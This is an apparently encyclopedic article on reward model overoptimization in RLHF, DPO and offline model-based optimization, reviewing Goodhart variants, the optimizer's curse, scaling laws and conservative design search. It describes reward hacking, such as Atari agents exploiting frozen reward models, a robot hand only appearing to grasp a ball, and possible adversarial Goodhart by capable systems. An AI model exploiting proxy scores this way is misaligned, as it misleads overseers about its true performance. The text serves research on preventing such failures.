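# Reward model overoptimization and model exploitation in offline model-based optimization

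## Why does maximizing a learned score find the score's mistakes?

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good an answer is, and it usually learns to do so from human comparisons of two answers. Training a language model to earn higher scores improves its answers at first, but beyond some point the answers get worse while the scores keep rising. This failure is called reward model overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

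Offline model-based optimization (offline MBO) has the same problem. It aims to find the best design, such as a protein or a material, using only a fixed record of past designs and their test results. A model fitted to this record, called the surrogate, predicts how new designs would perform, and a search for the design with the highest prediction tends to return one whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Closely related problems arise in training agents inside learned simulators and in attacks on image classifiers.

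### The common set-up

Let x be a candidate, such as a design, an answer or a plan of action. Each candidate has a true score f(x), which people care about but cannot easily measure. They have a dataset D of N candidates with measured results, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and they fit a model f̂ to it, typically by choosing the parameters that minimize the mean squared error, (1/N) Σ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². An optimizer then searches for the candidate with the highest proxy score, f̂(x). The model's error at a candidate is e(x) = f̂(x) − f(x), so f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x). A candidate can therefore have a high proxy score because its true score is high or because the model overestimates it.

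Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of that field, describe the plainest form of the search, gradient ascent:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇f̂(x_t)

The search starts from a design x₀. At each step, it computes which small change to the design would raise the surrogate's prediction fastest and makes that change with step size η. After T steps, it returns the current design. The search doesn't use the dataset once the surrogate has been fitted, so nothing stops it from moving far from every tested design.

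### Four fields that search a learned score

In offline MBO, x is the design and f(x) is the result of a real test. Kim and colleagues list protein engineering, materials discovery and neural architecture search among its uses, all cases where tests are slow or expensive. They contrast it with online optimization, which can run a limited number of new tests and so seeks out promising candidates about which the model is uncertain. An offline optimizer gets no such feedback, so offline methods often avoid uncertain candidates. Kim and colleagues call the exploitation of a surrogate's errors "objective hacking".

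Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. In the model-based version, the agent first learns from recorded experience how its environment responds to actions, then practises in the learned simulator. Here the candidate x is a policy, f(x) is the reward it would earn in the real environment, and f̂(x) is the reward it earns in the simulator. *RENEW* (2026) defines model exploitation as a policy finding transitions that the simulator misestimates and using them to earn returns that do not carry over to reality. *World Models* (2018) compares this to video game players finding a way to collect unlimited lives, except that the policy's loophole exists only in the simulator. An inaccurate simulator can also be harmless, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats two simulators that rank policies in the same order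 as equivalent, even if they predict different values.

Adversarial examples come from the study of classifiers, networks that assign labels to inputs such as photographs. An attacker searches for a small change to a photograph, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong label. Here f̂(x) is the network's score for the wrong label. The true score is whether the photograph shows that object, and it stays at zero. Gao and colleagues trace demonstrations of such attacks to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, and describe the field as very closely related to their own.

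Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a language model to human preferences. Developers start from a model already trained on human-written demonstrations, called the reference policy. Human labellers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one in each, and the developers train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. Because the data are comparisons, only differences between scores are meaningful. Gao and colleagues therefore set the zero point so that the reference policy's answers score 0 on average.

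Developers can use the reward model in two ways. In policy training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What comes out is a new policy π, a distribution over answers, and its true score is the average of f over the answers it produces. Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy π₀. The training then maximizes

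E_π[f̂(x)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the distribution of answers has moved, and λ sets the price per nat. The alternative is best-of-n, which leaves the language model as it is: draw n answers, keep the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n also moves the distribution of answers, and Gao and colleagues give the distance in closed form, log n − (n − 1)/n. That makes 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. To reach 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers per prompt.

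### Why a small average error is no protection

A model that has learned well from D makes small errors on average, at least on candidates like those in D. This is good enough for predictions about candidates chosen without regard to the model's score, because overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel.

An optimizer picks the candidate with the highest proxy score, which is the true score f(x) plus the error e(x). The winner can have a high true score, a high error, or some of each, and the proxy score alone doesn't show which. So even if the errors average exactly zero over all candidates, the winner's error is positive on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, a decision maker who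 takes the winning estimate at face value should expect disappointment.

The simplest case in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* has three options whose true value is exactly 0, and three independent estimates with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Choosing it does no harm, since the options are equally good, but the forecast is too high by 0.85 on average. This expected gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value, called the disappointment, shrinks as the true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a faulty simulation and found that, with true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard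 deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07. It grows with the number of candidates, and with 1,000 equal options the highest estimate would average 3.24. The curse is therefore largest in a search among many candidates of similar quality, which fairly describes a language model's answers to one prompt.

Hierarchical Bayesian analysis is a known remedy for the false forecast. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, credits the term to Smith and Winkler and notes that their paper and a similar one from the following year both use this method. In outline, the analyst treats the options as members of one population and pulls each estimate towards the population's average, more strongly where the estimate is noisier. If all estimates are equally noisy, their order stays the same, so the decision maker picks the same option but expects less from it.

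Selection would cause problems even if every candidate resembled the training data, but the search usually moves away from that data too. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning policies from fixed logs of past behaviour, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that standard machine learning methods are only expected to be accurate on inputs from the training distribution. A policy must act differently from the logged behaviour to improve on it, so the model has to predict outcomes that the log does not contain. The distribution shifts partly because a new policy visits new situations and partly, more subtly, because of the maximization itself.

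Levine and colleagues illustrate the effect of leaving the training data with an imitation example, which involves no maximizing and which they call somewhat orthogonal to their main subject. Suppose a policy learns from correct examples which action to take, errs in a fraction ε of the situations in its training data, and then acts for H steps. If the training data covers the situations the policy itself encounters, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes grows as Hε. If it covers only situations that another policy encounters, the bound grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead the policy somewhere unfamiliar, where it keeps making more. For ε = 1% and H = 100, ignoring a constant, the first bound is one mistake and the second is 100, which is a mistake at every step. Maximizing a learned score adds a further problem. The fitting procedure barely constrains f̂ away from D, so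 many models that agree on the data disagree elsewhere, and the optimizer moves toward wherever its particular model happens to increase.

### A worked example

Best-of-n makes both effects easy to calculate. Suppose the true score of a random answer follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The proxy score is their sum, so it has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. If m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the answer that best-of-n keeps has an average proxy score of 1.41m.

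To find how much of this is real, one needs the average true score of answers that have a given proxy score s. Gao and colleagues give the formula for normal variables. With both means at zero it is

E[true score | proxy score = s] = s · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. On average, the true score and the error then contribute to a high proxy score in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each contributes half, and the average true score of the candidate with the highest proxy score is 0.71 m, where m is the average true score of the best candidate.

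Now suppose the setup is the same except that one answer in 1,000 has a true score of −3 and a proxy score of 7. It might ramble in a way that the labellers never saw and the reward model overrates. Seven is about five standard deviations above the ordinary proxy average, so such an answer practically always wins if it is among the n. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100, and 63% for n = 1,000. The expected true score is the average of 0.71 m, when none appears, and −3, when at least one does, weighted by the chance of each.

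| n | KL divergence (nats) | m | Proxy score, noise only | True score, noise only | Proxy score, with the rare flaw | True score, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.22 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.88 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.11 | −1.05 |

With noise only, the proxy score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, and the absolute gap widens as n grows. This is disappointment but not overoptimization, because the winner's true score still rises with each increase in n. Anyone with only the proxy to go on should still choose the top-scoring answer, and should draw more answers if they are easy to generate.

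Because of the rare flaw, the true score peaks at about 1.37 near n = 60 and then falls. Somewhere past n = 500 it drops below 0, the average for an answer picked at random. The decline does not show up in the proxy score, which is higher with the flaw than without it in every row, so a developer who watched only the proxy would conclude that the flawed reward model was working better.

Ordinary checks on the reward model would not reveal the flaw either. It increases the mean squared error over random answers from 1.0 to 1.1 and lowers the correlation between proxy and true score from 0.71 to 0.68. A test set of 200 random answers would contain no answers affected by the flaw about four times in five.

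### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

The two halves of the example show selection on noise and failure outside the data, where the proxy no longer tracks quality as it did for ordinary answers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which classifies the ways optimizing a proxy breaks its connection to the goal, calls these regressional and extremal Goodhart, respectively.

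Manheim and Garrabrant call selection on noise *regressional* Goodhart. They model it as a metric equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise, and they hold that no choice of metric avoids it, because any inexact metric diverges from the goal in the tail. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region outside the data where the old relationship no longer holds. They describe two ways this can happen. In model insufficiency, the fitted relationship was a simplification that worked within the observed range, such as a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms were too small to matter. In a change of regime, the relationship was correct where people observed it but is different elsewhere, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

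*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayesian correction deals with it, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

The taxonomy's other two categories are *causal* and *adversarial* Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the proxy itself and breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the metric to pursue its own goals. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their 2022 experiments because they judged their models too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their findings might not hold for systems capable of them.

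The reassuring result for noise depends on the errors having thin tails, as normal errors do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines which form applies. If the errors have much longer tails than the true scores, an enormous proxy score nearly always comes from an enormous error on an answer of ordinary quality, so the winner's true score falls back towards the average as n grows. The rare flaw in the example, an error of 10 that affects one answer in 1,000, could also count as a long tail, so the border between the two mechanisms is less sharp than their names suggest. But the flawed answers are a recognizable kind of answer that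 is bad every time, and a reward model could learn to score them correctly if the comparisons included enough of them.

Gao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to real reward models. Under their assumptions about noise, regressional Goodhart alone would make the true score rise steadily with the proxy. In their experiments the true score rises and then falls, so either the noise breaks those assumptions or another mechanism is at work. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the fall, and they suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They infer this explanation from the shape of the curves and do not test it separately.

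## What happens when a language model is trained against a learned reward model?

In the worked example with the rare flaw, the true score rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers first saw this pattern in systems trained on video games, several years before anyone measured it.

### Early sightings

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the score. Instead, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model kept learning from comparisons of new clips throughout training. Christiano and colleagues also tried a variant that collected all its comparisons at the start. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the same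 rally repeated forever. They attributed this to drift, in which the agent's play changes until it reaches situations that the early clips did not cover, and to the reward model having captured only part of the true reward.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018) tested this more directly by freezing the reward model from a successful run and training a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising steeply while the game score collapsed. When the reward model kept learning, labellers could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common in the agent's play.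 Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, although noisy labels sometimes caused temporary drops in score in the other runs.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. In one experiment, a sentiment classifier replaced the human labeller, and a language model with 124 million parameters learned to write text that the classifier scored highly. Allowing the policy a larger KL divergence from its starting point increased its reward but made its writing less natural. The same work used human comparisons to train summarizers, which it calls "smart copiers". Copying isn't obviously an exploit, since people who compare summaries may well like the ones that stay close to the original.

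*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. It trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the trained policy's outputs.

None of this shows how far a developer can safely optimize a language model against a learned reward model. Finding out requires measuring the true score at many points during training, and each measurement requires many human comparisons.

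### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model instead. This model, which has 6 billion parameters and comes from the work on OpenAI's InstructGPT, provides the gold score, which their experiments define as the true score. They drew pairs of answers from the policy and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better, producing 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two smaller proxies that did barely better than chance.

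The policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized them against each proxy by best-of-n and by PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero except when studying the penalty itself. They scaled the gold scores to have variance 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that best-of-n selected as n increased, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model.

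| n | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

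The search finds the right answer by n = 10, but further searching replaces it with a tornado. The last row shows a problem for the experiment. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, and most people would disagree, but the experiment defines the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues list this gap between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. They give an example from outside their own experiments, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models tend to make correlated errors, so a gold model may rate the proxies more favorably than people would.

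### Two laws

On a single prompt the gold score jumps about, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues plot it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. They take the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The average gold score R then follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

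The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it.

In the best-of-n law, α is the initial slope of the gold score with respect to the distance d, and β sets how quickly that slope declines. In the reinforcement learning law, α is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, and β again measures the decline. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart (selection on noise). They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart (failure outside the training data).

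The peak of the best-of-n curve follows from setting its slope to zero:

dR/dd = α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β

At this distance, the law gives a peak score of α²/4β. (The caption to the paper's plot of predicted peaks gives α/2β as the score, but that is the distance.) The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning law has a slope of α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

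| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β, or 2 times the peak distance | e^(α/β), or 2.7 times the peak distance |

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score of best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about n = 147. The score is still 0.95 at n = 1,000 and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. It declines slowly with n because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, so a developer who uses ten times as many samples as the peak requires loses little.

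Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula still fit the gold scores, which is the best evidence for it. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They fitted its constants to the early part of each run and checked them against the rest, but they had already seen such runs when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also cannot be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated substantially worse.

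Proxy scores were harder to predict. They grow roughly linearly with d, but neither a straight line nor the gold-score formulas predicted them well at larger distances. A developer normally sees only the proxy score, but finding α and β, and therefore where the true score peaks, requires measuring the true score.

### What moves the peak

With the policy and the dataset held fixed, larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes, and β fell as the proxy grew. If β reflects failures outside the training data, larger reward models fail less severely there. Because the coefficients change smoothly, a developer can estimate the peak for a larger proxy from measurements on a few small ones.

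More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and larger proxies did not pass this threshold substantially earlier. Gao and colleagues say that some of their other internal results contradict this last finding, so it may be specific to their set-up. They also checked whether the small datasets had given the proxies too few training steps, and found that repeating the same comparisons did not make up for having too few different ones. On a test loss where guessing scores 0.693, proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons scored 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

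Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is somewhat surprising, since a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by today's standards.

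Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also took far more to fall from its peak. Best-of-n picks among answers that the reference policy already gives, while each reinforcement learning step starts from the previous one, and the KL divergence of reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When plotted against the proxy score, the two methods look alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak. A developer therefore can't infer much about a safe KL budget for one method from a safe budget for the other. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward can produce a large divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

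Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of various strengths and plotted gold score against KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the curve, and stopping an unpenalized run at that point would have given the same gold score. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

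On this evidence, a KL penalty limits the damage a flawed reward model can do but does not improve the reward model itself. Improving it takes other remedies, such as ensembles. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, which slows its drift from the reference policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues do not know why.

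### Collecting new comparisons along the way

Both Atari studies found that fresh feedback during training prevented lasting exploitation. The reinforcement learning law gives a rough estimate of what it is worth. Suppose the developers divide the total distance d into k equal rounds, and at the start of each round they collect new comparisons from the current policy and train a new reward model. Each round then covers a distance d/k and gains

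(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

and k such rounds add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round, k rounds gain β d log k. The gain grows with the distance d, and at a given distance each doubling of k adds the same amount. Relabelling does not reduce the part of the shortfall in α. Gao and colleagues attribute that part to noise, and every new reward model has its own noise.

The estimate assumes that the constants α and β stay the same in every round. It also assumes that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues infer from how KL divergence grew in their runs. These assumptions are generous. Adding β log k to α in the table above moves the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high, so each new reward model offers as much improvement as the first, however good the answers already are. That may be roughly true for two or three rounds but cannot go on for many, since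 the room for improvement shrinks and the law fails at very short distances. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum k, and they did not test it by running several rounds.

### The same hump without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the penalized objective of the previous section, in which λ is the price per nat. For any score r, the policy that maximizes this objective is known exactly:

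π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Conversely, any policy π implies a score for each answer. Up to a constant, this score is r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so it is high if the trained policy makes the answer much more likely than the reference policy π₀ does. Let u be the implied score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO adjusts the policy to minimize the loss ordinarily used to train a reward model, −log σ(u), where σ is the logistic function. The related methods IPO and SLiC instead minimize (u − 1)² and max(0, 1 − u), respectively.

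Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization in these methods too, even though no optimizer searches a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using all three methods and seven values of λ. They measured the true score as the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. For every method, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL budget did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

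The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other methods, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it hardly declined. IPO's squared penalty discourages the policy from pushing the preferred and rejected answers further apart than a fixed margin, whereas DPO's loss keeps shrinking as they separate.

The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, but they don't distinguish between the two laws.

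This can happen with no separate reward model to exploit because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and one labeller preferred A to B while another preferred B to A. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy treats A and B alike. Such a policy could give each of them half the probability, or it could give nearly all the probability to C, which no labeller saw. With real prompts, nearly every possible answer is missing from the comparisons, as C is here. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods did move probability onto sequences outside the data. In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so a mistake about unseen answers changes what the policy produces without any search.

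The share of the implied score that Rafailov and colleagues could predict from an answer's length alone was highest for the smallest model and for tight KL budgets. Weaker models seem to rely on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

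Their results also suggest that accuracy on comparisons may be a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied score had no visible relationship to the win rate. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that separate reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, so the two settings may differ here.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

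Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but could not find a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats, the largest gain in true score grows as

√(min(log M, K))

In their argument, each answer's true score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random answers, and the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Setting n = e^K gives a gain of about σ√(2K), which matches the linear rise of the best-of-n law for small d.

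The amount of comparison data sets a second limit on the gain, and the lower of the two limits applies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the others. Even a perfect procedure can only pick the best answer of those compared, so the gain cannot exceed about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Here p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, a rough measure of how much comparisons on some prompts help with others.

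In practice, K should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible improvement unused, and a larger one exceeds what the comparisons can support. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to log n − 1, this means that n can grow in proportion to the dataset. If p = 1 and the data are the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

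The advice is harder to turn into a number, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and the theory's upper limit does not quite meet the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove is achievable. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper limit stops growing at about 13 nats, while the construction in their proof stops at about 7. The theory therefore shows how the budget should grow, but its level has to be found by experiment.

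Aouad and colleagues used newer and larger models than the 2022 experiments did. The 70-billion-parameter reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward supplies the gold score. The proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to user prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. The researchers ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. They also reweighted the same pool of answers by exp(proxy score/λ), which imitates the ideal result of penalized reinforcement learning.

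With noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99% of the variance in these peak scores. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, against 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M, which rules out anything close to proportional returns from more data. The evidence for the square root over plain log M is weaker, because log M explained 99.0% in the same case. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M runs only from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range it and its square root are almost straight-line functions of each other. For the two larger proxies, a statistical test did favour the square root. When the labels were noisy, so that about a third of them differed from the noiseless ones, √(log M) explained about 95 or 96% of the variance, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

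Under this law, the true score levels off as the optimization budget grows, whereas under the earlier laws it rises and then falls. The bound describes the best possible use of the comparisons, and the proof achieves its gain with an ideal proxy, the average true score given the comparisons. This proxy is right on average even for the answer it ranks highest, much like the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler apply to the optimizer's curse. Optimizing it too hard therefore doesn't lower the expected true score. A neural network trained on the same comparisons has no such guarantee, which is why the true score can fall once the budget passes what the data support.

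Aouad and colleagues also located each peak using the gold score, which a developer working with human labels would have to estimate at some expense. They did not test human labels or actual reinforcement learning, and name both as next steps.

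## How does offline model-based optimization avoid designs that its model overrates?

Gao and colleagues could see the true score fall because they could check designs against a gold model throughout the search. A protein engineer with a fixed dataset has no such model, and learns that a design was overrated only after making and testing it. Offline MBO methods therefore have to guard against overrated designs in advance. Some keep the surrogate's predictions unchanged and restrict the search to designs that resemble the data. Others train the surrogate differently, so that it tends to underestimate unfamiliar designs.

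### Why plain gradient ascent fails

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) collected eight test problems that later work has often reused. One is to find a sequence of eight DNA letters that binds strongly to a certain protein. Another is to find a material that superconducts at a high temperature, with its formula given as the number of atoms of each of 86 elements. Two more are to design the bodies of simulated four-legged robots, Ant and D'Kitty, by choosing the size, angle and position of their limbs, which takes 60 numbers for Ant and 56 for D'Kitty. The largest problem, Hopper, is to set all 5,126 weights of a small neural network that controls a hopping robot.

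The difficulty is clear in Hopper, whose dataset holds 3,200 controllers, each a list of 5,126 numbers. The controllers can differ from one another in at most 3,199 independent directions, so the data do not vary in at least 1,927 others. The fitted network's predictions still rise or fall in those directions because of its starting weights and architecture, and gradient ascent follows these slopes.

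Such moves are usually harmful, because good designs fill only a small part of the space. When Trabucco and colleagues drew 3,200 designs at random for several of their tasks, the designs generally performed worse than the best one in the dataset. Small changes can also do harm. On D'Kitty, turning the base of one front leg is enough to ruin the robot's performance.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, plotted the true score at every step of plain gradient ascent. The score reached a good value after a certain number of steps and soon got worse, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in language models. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar case in biology, in which a search optimized sequences against a surrogate fitted to part of a DNA dataset,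 and a separate model, not used in the search, evaluated the final sequences. The surrogate's score kept climbing, but the separate model's evaluation showed that the surrogate overestimated the sequences.

Staying near the data can help avoid overrated designs, but a method that forbids all unfamiliar designs would also forbid any that beat everything in the data. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco and colleagues give a toy example in which the true score is −x² − y². Suppose the dataset includes the designs (0, 3) and (3, 0), which both score −9. A model that has learned that x and y contribute separately to the score can combine the better value of each to reach (0, 0), which scores 0. They suggest that a protein's fluorescence breaks down in a similar way, into contributions from neighbouring amino acids.

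Engineers who optimize with approximate models of slow simulations have long handled the trade-off with trust regions. The search may move only a limited distance before the full simulation is run to check the model's prediction, and the limit then widens or narrows depending on how accurate the prediction was. Offline methods cannot run this check, so they have to decide beforehand how far to trust the model.

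### Searching among designs like the data

One approach is to look for designs that are both plausible and promising. Kim and colleagues express it with Bayes' rule:

p(x | high score) ∝ p(x) · P(high score | x)

The first factor measures how typical the design x is of the designs in the dataset, and the second comes from the surrogate. In 2019, Brookes, Park and Listgarten turned this into a search procedure called conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS). Trabucco and colleagues describe it in *Design-Bench* as follows.

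1. Fit a generative model p₀ to the dataset. This is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses designs into short codes and learns to turn codes back into designs, so that random codes yield new designs resembling the old ones.
2. Draw a batch of designs from the current model p_t, which starts out as p₀.
3. Give each design xᵢ the weight [p₀(xᵢ)/p_t(xᵢ)] · P(f̂(xᵢ) ≥ h). The second factor is the chance, according to the surrogate, that the design reaches a threshold h.
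4. Retrain the generative model on the batch, counting each design in proportion to its weight, and go back to step 2.

Weighting designs drawn from p_t by p₀/p_t makes them count as if they had come from p₀, so the target remains p₀(x) · P(f̂(x) ≥ h) however many rounds the search runs. Suppose a familiar design has a density of 0.01 under p₀ and, according to the surrogate, a 50% chance of reaching the threshold h, while a strange design has a density of 0.00001 and a predicted chance of 100%. The products are 0.005 and 0.00001, so the familiar design is 500 times as likely under the target. The KL-penalized policy of the previous section, π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), has the same form.

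CbAS does not correct the surrogate's errors on plausible designs. The surrogate was trained on designs distributed like p₀, but after t rounds the search applies it to designs distributed like p_t. Autofocusing (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) refits the surrogate in each round, weighting its squared error on each training design xᵢ by p_t(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ). A training design that is twice as likely under p_t as under p₀ therefore counts double.

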